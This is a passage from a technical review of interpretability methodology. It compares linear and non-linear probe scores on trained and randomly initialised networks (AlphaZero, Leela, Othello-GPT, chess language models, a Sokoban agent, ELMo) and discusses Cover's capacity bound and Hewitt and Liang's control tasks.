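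A king and the knight or pawn attacking it always fit inside a 3×3 window, so the first layer can cover both pieces. For a bishop on a1 attacking a king on h8, the network needs two blocks to cover both squares. McGrath and colleagues explain the gradual rise of threat-related scores in AlphaZero partly by the slow spread of information through the convolutions. The reach of an untrained network grows at the same rate, so its scores could also rise with depth. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same layer of both networks. If researchers compared layer 10 of the trained network with layer 1 of the untrained one, they would attribute to training a reach that comes from the architecture.

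### How many positions a probe can separate

With 16,384 activations, one might suspect that a linear probe could fit any labels at all. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out when this happens. Take N points described by D numbers each, counting the probe's constant as one of them, and give every point a yes or no label. If the points are in general position, meaning roughly that they do not line up by coincidence, the number of labellings that some linear probe fits perfectly is

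2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, D − 1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Dividing by the 2ᴺ possible labellings gives the share that a probe can fit. This share equals the probability of fewer than D heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 as long as N is no larger than D, and exactly one half when N = 2D.

For AlphaZero's layers, a probe could fit half of all possible labellings of about 2 × 16,384 = 32,768 positions. With 400 fewer positions it could fit almost 99% of labellings, and with 400 more only about 1%. The smallest training set that McGrath and colleagues used for a binary concept had 50,363 positions, too many for their probes to have simply memorised the labels. Fitting an arbitrary labelling of that set would be as unlikely as getting at most 16,384 heads from fair coin tosses when the expected number is about 25,181, a shortfall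 of 78 standard deviations.

The board encoding has a much lower threshold, below 12,000 positions, because at most 5,911 of its 7,616 inputs can vary independently. The planes for repetitions, castling rights, side to move and move counters each repeat one number 64 times, and pawns never stand on the first or last rank. A probe on random activations can therefore fit far more arbitrary labellings than a probe on the input. The activations may also contain redundancies, so their threshold of 32,768 is an upper estimate too.

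Cover's result matters most for small datasets. The study of human-AI alignment in chess by Lomasov and colleagues used at most 1,500 positions, and two of its methods read 1,024 activations at one place in the sequence. Cover's halfway point for that many activations is about 2,050 positions, so a linear probe without a penalty could fit practically any labelling of the training positions. But this applies only to the training data. A probe that fits random labels perfectly still does no better than guessing on new positions, so a high test score requires structure that carries over to them.

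### Ways to build the baseline

"The same architecture with random weights" can mean several things, and each version answers a slightly different question.

| Construction | What stays from the trained network | What a gain over it points to |
|---|---|---|
| New random draw | The architecture | Training in general |
| Checkpoint at step zero | The architecture and the actual starting weights | This particular training run |
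| Weights redrawn with the trained mean and variance | The typical size of the weights in each layer | The pattern of the weights, beyond their size |
| Trained weights shuffled within each layer | The exact set of weight values | The same, without assuming a bell curve |
| Only some layers re-initialised | Everything in the other layers | Training of the re-initialised layers |
| Trained activations multiplied by a random rotation | All distances and angles between activations | Single activations that line up with the concept |

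The last row involves no random network, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes it among its alternatives. A rotation leaves the score of an unpenalised linear probe unchanged, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same predictions. It can lower the score of a probe with an L1 penalty by spreading a concept from one activation over thousands. McGrath and colleagues found that their probes needed only a small fraction of the activations in each layer, and concluded that individual channels specialise. Rotating the trained activations would test that conclusion directly.

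The initial size of the weights determines how much each residual block changes the values it copies. Some implementations set the last scaling factor in every block to zero, so the untrained blocks add nothing. Every layer would then be an exact copy of the first, and no unit would combine pieces from outside a 3×3 window. The untrained-network baseline for opposite-coloured bishops would stay near its first-layer value in every layer. With ordinary random blocks, the baseline could rise after the first block, so two researchers who initialise the untrained network differently could report quite different gains for the same trained network.

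Training also changes the size of the weights, and that alone can affect a comparison. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of random language model. Models whose weights were redrawn at random with the trained model's mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than the step-zero checkpoint did, especially at larger model sizes. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights explains the difference. A gain over the step-zero checkpoint may therefore come partly from the change in weight size and not only from what the network learned about its task.

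AlphaZero's convolutional layers use batch normalisation to shift and rescale their sums, and at test time it relies on means and variances collected during training. An untrained network has none, and the usual defaults of mean 0 and variance 1 leave the sums unchanged. Some input planes, such as those for castling rights, are the same in many positions and can push a unit's sum well above or below zero in almost every position. The ReLU then stays on or off nearly all the time and adds no new combinations of the inputs. Computing the means and variances from a sample of positions would centre the sums, so that more units switch on or off between positions. This should raise the baseline for concepts like opposite-coloured bishops.

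The scale of the activations also changes how strongly the penalty affects the probe. If the untrained network's activations are ten times smaller, the probe needs weights ten times larger, and the L1 penalty on those weights is ten times as large. The penalty could then lower the baseline, just as it made material difference look unreadable from the input. Standardising every activation on the training set removes most of this problem. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) do this before fitting each probe in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*.

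One random network is rarely enough, because a single draw may happen to score high or low. The three draws of REVE in the negative-control study agreed closely, with scores from 0.687 to 0.696, but one draw alone could not have shown that the spread was so small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns repeated draws into a statistical test. Given B random networks, of which k score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

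p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With three random networks, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.25, however far the trained network outperforms them. With twenty, the minimum is 0.048. A step-zero checkpoint is only one random network, so it is not enough for this test on its own, but it is the most direct measure of what one training run changed.

Researchers also have to choose the layer without looking at the test scores. Jeon and colleagues found that picking the layer with the best test score, rather than choosing it on validation data, raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average. With twenty layers to choose from, a small gain for the trained network could come entirely from choosing the layer on test scores.

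Pálsson and Björnsson describe the untrained network as a lower bound on the score, which is a useful guide, but the trained network isn't guaranteed to score higher. Training can discard board details that are irrelevant to the next move or the outcome, whereas random weights haven't been adjusted to discard them. A negative gain means training made the concept harder to read out at that layer.

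### Random networks outside games

By 2019, studies of sentence encoders had shown that probes can succeed on networks with random weights. Recent work finds the same in other kinds of network, some of it in settings close to chess. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) trained linear probes on a network that designs molecules step by step. The probes predicted eleven properties, including size, polarity and drug-likeness. Chemistry software computes the labels from the molecule, much as Stockfish's code computes a chess concept from the board. Probes on an untrained network with the same architecture predicted every property about as well as probes on the trained one, and the two scores for drug-likeness were within 0.005 of each other.

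A S and colleagues attribute this to the architecture and the description of the atoms in the input. That explanation fits the properties they chose. Size is close to a sum over atoms, just as material is a sum over pieces, and random weights preserve sums well. Their result is weaker evidence about concepts that depend on particular arrangements.

The EEG evidence is mixed. Jeon and colleagues compared six trained networks with untrained copies. For three of them, the random weights did at least as well as the trained ones at recognising sleep stages and emotions. In the negative-control study, by contrast, training raised REVE's score by about 0.10. Whether training helps seems to depend on the network and the task, so an untrained baseline from one study cannot replace a missing one in another.

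Heap and colleagues extended the question to sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn without labels to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers often judge these features by asking a language model to describe when each one is active, then testing whether the description identifies the examples that activate it. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for models with random weights as for trained ones. When the researchers replaced each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word occurred, the scores fell to near chance, so the method needs some consistent structure in the input.

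Heap and colleagues' explanation resembles the first step of the mechanism in AlphaZero. If the input is a mixture of a few active features, x = Dz, then random weights W turn it into Wx = (WD)z, which mixes the same features in different directions. Their toy experiments suggest that random non-linear layers may even make such structure sparser. The features found in random and trained models still differed. In random models they tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, while in trained models they became less tied to single words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual scores fail to show anything extra that autoencoders find in trained models, not that there is nothing extra.

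*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a much clearer difference between trained and random weights. It searched single activations of three language models for 175 candidate features and counted how many passed a score of 0.75. With random weights, no candidates passed in two of the models and 11 passed in the third. The two findings are compatible if random weights spread information over many activations. A probe or an autoencoder could then collect it with a weighted sum, while a search through single activations would mostly miss it.

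Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and left the language model trained. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The result casts doubt on the autoencoder as a measuring tool, but it doesn't show what an untrained language model contains.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes from such results that every interpretability finding should have to beat a randomised network as well as chance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem. It compares probes on BERT, a trained language model, with probes on 100 random versions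 of it. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers.

The sentiment result may partly reflect the small dataset. The probes trained on about 900 sentences at a time, and BERT has 768 activations per layer, so by Cover's count an unpenalised probe could have fitted almost any labels. Scores are noisy under those conditions, which could make a real advantage of the trained model hard to detect. The test can also overstate the trained model's advantage. In the experiment on places, the trained model's last layers differed from the random versions by about 25 standard deviations, although the word embeddings already held much of the spatial information. A tiny p-value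 shows that a gain is unlikely to be chance, but the scores are needed to tell how large the gain is.

The paper argues that many of the fixes proposed for these failures, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are themselves statistical controls that researchers have introduced case by case. This is its response to the objection that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. It also concedes that beating a random network is a weak test. A trained network can pass it and still contain only something that correlates with the concept.

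Board games may be less prone to the problem that Heap and colleagues found. They cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that many concepts in language are rare and tied to particular words, so random weights pass them on almost intact, while a concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. This argument applies to sparse autoencoders, which search for rare features. A concept probe is trained on labels and can use any weighted sum of activations that predicts them, whether the concept is rare or common, so its baseline on an untrained chess network could still be high.

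## Trained against untrained networks: the measurements

In chess and Othello comparisons, the measured gain from training ranges from 4 to 77 percentage points. Some of that spread reflects real differences between networks and concepts. Much of the rest depends on how much information the baseline already contains, which differs between networks that receive the board and those that receive only a list of moves.

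### Chess networks that receive the board

The AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues contains the most complete comparison. It reports scores for all 20 layers at checkpoints (saved copies of the network) across a million training steps, starting from random weights at step zero. The positions and labels stayed the same throughout, so any change in score has to come from the network.

For Stockfish's total score, the r² is very low early in training. It begins to climb after about 16,000 steps, exceeds 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards, and levels off at about 128,000. Nearly all of that 0.75 therefore comes from training, although McGrath and colleagues show these scores as plots, so the difference can't be read to two decimal places. The scores for many other concepts start to rise at around 32,000 steps, only 3% of the way through the run, and the network's choice of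 opening moves changes quickly in the same period. A second training run produced very similar plots. A single run could not have shown how much of a gain is peculiar to one set of trained weights.

In the trained network, scores for check, for the chance to capture a queen and for Stockfish's threat term rise over the first several layers, while the score for a threat of mate in one by the opponent rises through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, without the tree search. The step-zero probes make that more plausible, because a random network has the same convolutions and so the same reach across the board. However, a probe could still score well by picking up on an exposed king with enemy pieces nearby, which accompanies many mate threats, instead of the threat itself.

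Probe accuracy for some concepts peaks in an early layer of the trained network and then falls sharply. Stockfish's threats, its middlegame material score and its imbalance term, which adjusts for the combination of pieces each side has, follow this pattern. For imbalance, the fall in later layers appears only after about 100,000 training steps, so further training made the term harder to read there. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses the information and discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A study that probed only the last layer would report a much smaller gain for these concepts than one that probed every layer.

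Lomasov and colleagues found a similar decline with depth in another chess network and interpreted it as a drift away from human concepts. In AlphaZero, the score for threats first rises over the early layers, so its early peak partly reflects computation by the network, not just information copied from the input.

A simple count of the material difference (which looked unreadable from the input because of the probe's penalty) becomes easier to predict with depth, unlike Stockfish's middlegame material score. Two versions of what a chess player would call the same concept can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about where in the network it is clearest.

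Other concepts hardly change. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop has a low score even at its peak, and a few concepts stay near zero at every layer and every step. Most of the failures involve pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect the sparsity penalty, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe needs weights for all of them. The bishop-and-pawn concept is also difficult because it depends on the colour of two squares together, like the opposite-coloured bishops discussed earlier. At the other extreme, some concepts have high scores throughout, including at the input. Their gain from training is close to zero, which shows only that training did not make the information easier to extract. The trained network may still contain and use it.

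A probe's gain from training can reflect something other than the concept it is meant to predict, as the errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score show. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the largest 0.05% of errors in the test set. In 12 of them, the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation can leave such captures out because its search continues through exchanges. There is more reason for AlphaZero's network to include them. The probe had apparently picked up AlphaZero's own assessment of the position, which training had made readable from the network. That assessment differs from Stockfish's in the middle of a queen exchange but agrees with it most of the time, so it raises the probe's r² for predicting Stockfish's score.

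### Moves two turns ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that works much like AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version whose network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate vector of 768 activations for each square of the board. They switched off the search and tested whether the activations for a position contain the move that the current player will make after the opponent's reply.

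The concept is the square on which that later move lands. The data come from chess puzzles with a single winning line. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and removed those that a much smaller version of Leela could solve. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles where the full network gave at least 50% probability to each of the player's correct moves and where the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles, 70% for training the probes and 30% for testing them.

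The probe multiplies activations from two squares. Let h(t) be the activations for the square where the first move lands, and h(y) those for a candidate square y. The probe gives y the score

(U·h(y)) · (V·h(t)) + c,

where U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers and c is a constant. The candidate with the highest score is the prediction. This form is more flexible than a weighted sum, because it can detect combinations of what the network stores on the two squares.

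Probe accuracy on the trained network peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a randomly initialised copy, 77 percentage points lower. Guessing among 64 squares would give 1.6%, so the random copy carries some useful information, presumably about where the pieces stand and which squares they can reach, but far too little to explain the trained network's score.

The 77-point gain was measured on an unusual set of positions. The filter selected puzzles that the trained network solves, including finding the later move when given the later position. The gain would almost certainly be smaller on ordinary positions, where many future moves depend on the opponent's choice. Jenner and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions.

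The form of the probe also favours the trained network. Jenner and colleagues modelled it on one of that network's attention heads, a component that moves information between squares, after noticing that this head often connects the landing squares of the two moves. A random copy has no such head, and a different form of probe might extract more from it. Overfitting could also lower the baseline, because U and V have 2 × 32 × 768 = 49,152 weights, about three for every training puzzle, and the probes had no penalty on their weights. But these effects would have to be enormous to close a gap of 77 points.

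The margins of error, 1 point for the trained network and 2 for the random one, come from five training runs of the probe and the limited number of test puzzles. They do not include variation between random networks, because all five probes used the same random copy.

Cruz (2025) extends the look-ahead result in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, which reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although how far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that it calls "forgotten", to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is then overridden. According to its title, learned priors override the look-ahead, so a network can choose a wrong move even when a probe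 scores much higher on it than on a network with random weights.

### Othello from a list of moves

Probing AlphaZero or Leela for the contents of e5 would be pointless, because the board encoding contains the answer and random weights largely preserve it. Trained and untrained networks would both score close to 100%, so the gain from training would be about zero. A network that receives only the moves has to work out the board from them. Random weights can preserve the list of moves but do not apply the rules of the game to it, so the gain from training should be much larger for the same concept when the input has no board.

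*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) tested this with Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips every line of enemy discs trapped between it and another disc of its own colour. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the moves so far. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games by human players. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

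Linear probes on the version trained with random games reached a peak accuracy of 79.6% after layer 3, only 7.2 points above the 72.4% for the untrained network at the same layer. For the version trained on human games, accuracy peaked at 76.4% after layer 4, a gain of only 4.4 points. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

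They then used probes with one hidden layer of ReLU units. For the network trained on random games, accuracy rose to 98.3% using activations from after layer 7, which was 24.5 points above the 73.8% that the same probe scored on the untrained network. For the network trained on human games, the best accuracy was 90.6%, using activations from after layer 4, a gain of 16.4 points.

The more flexible probe raised the untrained network's scores by only 1 to 3 points, depending on the layer. This is strong evidence that the probe was not working out the board by itself, because a probe that could do so from the moves should have done much better on random activations that still contain information about those moves. The comparison also helps with a weakness in the data. Li and colleagues split individual positions at random into training and test sets, so positions from one game can appear in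 both. Any benefit from this overlap should also raise the untrained network's scores, which stayed near 74%.

Why does a random network reach even 72–74%? Always answering "empty" is correct 52.95% of the time. Emptiness is also easy to read from the moves, because a disc never leaves its square. A square outside the centre is occupied exactly when it appears in the list, and the four centre squares are always occupied. Someone who recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score

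52.95 + 47.05/2 = 76.5%.

The untrained network comes within a few points of this. Its score can therefore come mostly from information about which squares players have used, with little or no information about the discs' colours. The colours are harder to work out, because a disc's colour depends on whether it has been flipped an odd or even number of times, and each flip depends on the state of a whole line.

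The calculation also shows that a linear probe given the complete list of moves would be a tougher baseline than the untrained network, because it could recognise every empty square and so score at least 76.5%. It could probably score higher by using the move numbers, since Black usually plays the odd-numbered moves and many discs keep their original colour. Against this baseline, the non-linear probe's gain would be at most 21.8 points instead of 24.5.

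### The same network with different labels

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, reported that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. For the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, they changed the probe's classes from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, up from at most 75.0% with the old labels.

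The reason is the same mismatch in point of view that can make material unreadable from AlphaZero's input. If the activations record whether a disc belongs to the player to move, a linear probe cannot recover the disc's colour, because it would have to reverse its reading on every other turn. A probe with hidden units can make that reversal, which explains why the non-linear probes succeeded with the old labels.

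The network and the information in its activations were the same in both cases, so a small gain for a linear probe can mean that the researchers chose an awkward definition of the concept. A large gain is less likely to come from the choice of definition alone, because relabelling cannot easily produce a score of 99.6% from activations that contain nothing about the colours.

The random-network baseline in this study seems too low. Nanda and colleagues report 34–37% for linear probes on a random network, which would make the gain about 65 points. Choosing among three labels at random gives 33%, always answering "empty" gives about 53%, and their own baseline of picking the most common label for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%. Li and colleagues had found 71–73% for linear probes on a randomised network. Changing the colour labels to "mine" and "yours" should not remove the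 part of that score that comes from recognising empty squares. More likely, something went wrong in fitting or scoring the later baseline, or the two studies measured it differently. Judging by the earlier figures, the gain for "mine" and "yours" is probably nearer 27 points than 65.

The first column of Nanda and colleagues' results is also an unreliable input-layer baseline. They define it as the activations before the first layer, which hold only the latest move and its place in the sequence. The probe for black and white scores 62.2% there, about the same as guessing the most common labels. The probe for mine and yours scores 90.9%, which is too high to come from the latest move alone, so its row probably starts one layer later. If so, a single trained layer is enough to make most of the board linearly decodable.

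Nanda and colleagues also probed for whether the latest move flipped a given disc. The F1 score, which combines the share of flips the probe finds with the share of its reported flips that are real, rose from 0.75 in the first column to 0.97 five layers later. They give no random-network score beside these figures. The rise shows that the network made flips easier to read with depth, but not how much of the starting score came from training.

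Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. All of them reached up to 99% accuracy in a test called unsupervised grounding. They consider this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the earlier work. The agreement between the trained models makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to one architecture, but it doesn't measure how much training contributed in each model.

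### Chess from a list of moves

Linear probes gave poor results on Othello-GPT when it was trained on human games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, by Adam Karvonen, tested whether the small number of those games was the cause. Karvonen trained language models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million chess games from Lichess, written in ordinary notation and read one character at a time. The linear probes classified each square into one of 13 classes, one for an empty square and one for each of the six piece types in either colour. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000.

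The best probe on the 16-layer model identified 99.6% of squares correctly, against 74.7% on a randomised model of the same size. For the 8-layer model, the figures were 99.1% and 75.0%. The gains, 24.9 and 24.1 points, are close to the gain for the non-linear probes in Othello. Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves, so no single probe had to handle a changing point of view.

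As in Othello, a baseline near 75% is less impressive than it sounds. If 20 pieces remain, answering "empty" everywhere is correct for 44 of the 64 squares, or 69%. Early in the game, a probe can also guess that pieces are still on their starting squares. Scores for each type of piece are more informative, because a probe that always answers "empty" gets no credit for finding knights. Karvonen also reports such scores.

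These figures compare each model at its best layer, which can differ between models. Board accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller trained model, while the larger one reached a similar level only at layer 12. The choice of layer can't explain gaps as large as those between the trained and random models, but it could matter for a concept with a gain of only a few points.

Karvonen also tested for the strength of the players. The probes classified White's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, as below 1550 or above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The 16-layer model reached 90.5% and its randomised counterpart 69.3%. The smaller trained model reached 88.6% and its randomised counterpart 70.2%. Unlike material or check, playing strength can't be read from the board, since a strong player and a weak one can reach the same position, so the network has to infer it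 from the style of the moves.

An earlier attempt to predict the exact rating gave an average error of 150 points for the trained model and 215 for the random one. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so predictions near the middle of that range were never far wrong. An error of 150 points is less impressive when random weights achieve 215. Removing the players with mid-range ratings made the comparison clearer, but also made the task easier than judging players in general.

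The probes for rating became more accurate in deeper layers of the random models, which Karvonen calls peculiar. This is possibly because each random layer mixes information from more of the text in new ways, and some of those mixtures happen to correlate with playing strength. In the untrained Othello network, the accuracy of linear probes fell slowly with depth, from 73.3% to 71.1%. Depth can so raise or lower an untrained baseline, which is another reason to compare trained and untrained networks at the same layer.

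Heap and colleagues cite *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which used models of this kind, as showing that sparse autoencoders do better on trained chess models than on random ones. An autoencoder learns its features without board labels, so it is less able than a concept probe to construct the board on its own. The difference between trained and random models is therefore easier to attribute to the models.

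### Planned moves in Sokoban

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in model of the game. The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the 8×8 board, and carries these activations from one step to the next.

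Bush and colleagues tested two concepts for each square: the direction from which the player will next enter it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The labels come from what the network did later in the game, so a successful probe predicts the network's future behaviour.

The main baseline was a probe on the raw observation, which marks each square with one of seven possible contents. It had the same field of view as the probe on the network. A 1×1 probe used only the square in question, and a 3×3 probe also used its neighbours. The training and test data came from different puzzles, so no game could appear in both.

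Since "never" is by far the most common answer, Bush and colleagues gave each of the five possible answers its own F1 score and averaged them. In the second layer, averaging their published scores gives the following results:

| Concept and field of view | Raw observation | Network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step, 1×1 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Next step, 3×3 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Next push, 1×1 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
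| Next push, 3×3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

The 1×1 baseline had little chance of doing well. It has seven possible inputs and gives a fixed answer for each, so it must predict the same thing for a box in the corner as for a box in the middle of the board. It predicted "never" for almost every square and "right" for some, probably those with boxes. It did not predict "up", "down" or "left" at all. Always predicting "never" would give an average F1 of about 0.18, so the baseline's 0.23 is only slightly better.

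Adding the neighbouring squares doubled the baseline for both concepts and barely changed the network's scores. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network stores its plan for a square at that square. The inference is reasonable, and wider probes of 5×5 and 7×7 squares gave the same pattern. But the gain over the baseline also depends on the probe's field of view. For the next step, the gain falls from 0.63 to 0.43, mainly because the baseline probe receives more of the board.

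Matching the field of view also doesn't give the two probes the same information. The network's convolutions spread information between squares at every update, so the activations at one square can draw on distant parts of the board, while the raw observation covers only that square. Part of the gain could therefore come from the architecture, which brings information about nearby walls and boxes to the square even with random weights. Probing an untrained copy on the same observations, with the trained network's later moves as labels, would measure that part.

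Keeping those labels would be important. Bush and colleagues also probed a checkpoint every million game steps for the first 50 million of the network's 250 million steps of training, and found that both concepts became readable mostly at the start. They tested each checkpoint on games it had played itself, so the labels changed along with the network, whereas the AlphaZero study used the same labels for every checkpoint. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and no probe could predict random moves well from the current position, so a low score at the beginning of training would partly reflect this randomness.

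The raw-observation baseline was most useful when Bush and colleagues tested whether the network stores its plan as a sequence of actions, one for each of the next ten steps. Probes that received a whole layer did only slightly better than probes on the whole observation. They concluded that the network does not represent its plan this way, and that the small gain probably came from what it stores about individual squares. Without the baseline, the probes' better-than-chance accuracy could have looked like evidence that the network stores such a sequence.

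### Comparing the gains

The gain from training depends on the baseline score as well as on the network. In the 16-layer chess language model, training removed 24.9 of the 25.3 percentage points of error that remained with random weights, or 98%. In Leela, it removed 77 of 85 points, or 91%, so Leela had the larger gain but the smaller share of errors removed. The Sokoban gains can't be compared with these because they use a different score and a different kind of baseline.

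| Network and layer | Concept | Probe | Baseline | Baseline score | Trained score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, after layer 10 | Stockfish's total score | Linear, sparse | Start of training | Very low | r² above 0.75 | Most of 0.75 |
| Leela, layer 12 | Landing square two turns ahead | Bilinear | Random weights | 15% | 92% | 77 points |
| Othello-GPT, human games, layer 4 | Black, white or empty | Linear | Random weights | 72.0% | 76.4% | 4.4 points |
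| Othello-GPT, human games, layer 4 | Black, white or empty | Non-linear | Random weights | 74.2% | 90.6% | 16.4 points |
| Othello-GPT, random games, layer 3 | Black, white or empty | Linear | Random weights | 72.4% | 79.6% | 7.2 points |
| Othello-GPT, random games, layer 7 | Black, white or empty | Non-linear | Random weights | 73.8% | 98.3% | 24.5 points |
| Othello-GPT, random games, best layer | Mine, yours or empty | Linear | Random weights | 34.4% (doubtful) | 99.6% | 65.2 points (probably near 27) |
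| Chess language model, 16 layers, best layer | Contents of a square | Linear | Random weights | 74.7% | 99.6% | 24.9 points |
| Chess language model, 8 layers, best layer | Contents of a square | Linear | Random weights | 75.0% | 99.1% | 24.1 points |
| Chess language model, 16 layers, best layer | Strong or weak player | Linear | Random weights | 69.3% | 90.5% | 21.2 points |
| Chess language model, 8 layers, best layer | Strong or weak player | Linear | Random weights | 70.2% | 88.6% | 18.4 points |
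| Sokoban network, layer 2 | Direction of next step | Linear, 3×3 | Raw observation | F1 0.46 | F1 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Sokoban network, layer 2 | Direction of next push | Linear, 3×3 | Raw observation | F1 0.52 | F1 0.95 | 0.42 |

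## Control tasks: random labels and shuffled boards

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows what training added to a probe's score, but not how much of the score comes from what the probe itself learned. A control task tests this by training the same kind of probe on a task the network had no reason to learn. If the probe does nearly as well on the control task as on the real concept, its high score is weak evidence that the network represents the concept.

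### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. They were concerned that a probe could memorise each word's tag. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a probe could learn that "walk" goes with "verb" without using anything the language model had computed about the word's role in the sentence.

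To measure this, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every distinct word and kept it fixed. If "walk" drew "preposition", it counted as a preposition in every training and test sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. It can still do well on new sentences, because the same words come back. If a share s of the test words also occurs in the training data, and guessing is right for a share q of the rest, the highest accuracy to expect is

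s + (1 − s)q.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have memorised most of its answers.

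Hewitt and Liang then compared both ELMo layers with an untrained recurrent layer that received ELMo's learned word representations as input. Subtracting their selectivities from their accuracies gives the control scores:

| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
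| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Probes are more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use a word's identity to predict its tag, and that identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input. The same argument applies when the second layer is compared with the untrained layer. A linear probe is only 0.3 points more accurate on the second layer, and a probe with a hidden layer is 0.1 points less accurate. But probes are much worse at memorising words from the second layer, so more of their accuracy there probably comes from what ELMo learned about grammar.

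A weakness of this argument is that a layer can become more selective just by retaining less information about which word it is processing, without representing grammar any better. With the linear probe, accuracy on real tags fell by 0.6 points from the first ELMo layer to the second, while accuracy on random tags fell by 6.0. The second layer's advantage in selectivity therefore comes entirely from its lower control score.

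*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Accuracy on random labels is supposed to measure what the probe can do by itself, but it dropped substantially for all three probing methods when a random language model replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang accept a version of this, comparing probes to craftspeople whose results depend on both their skill and their materials. Selectivity is a property of a probe and a layer together, so a difference in selectivity between two layers can come from either the real task or the control.

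### A random target for every chess position

The control task for words works because words recur. Chess positions rarely recur after the opening, and McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates from their AlphaZero data. If every position had a fixed random label, s would be 0, and even a probe that had memorised every training label could be expected to reach at most q, the accuracy of guessing, on new positions.

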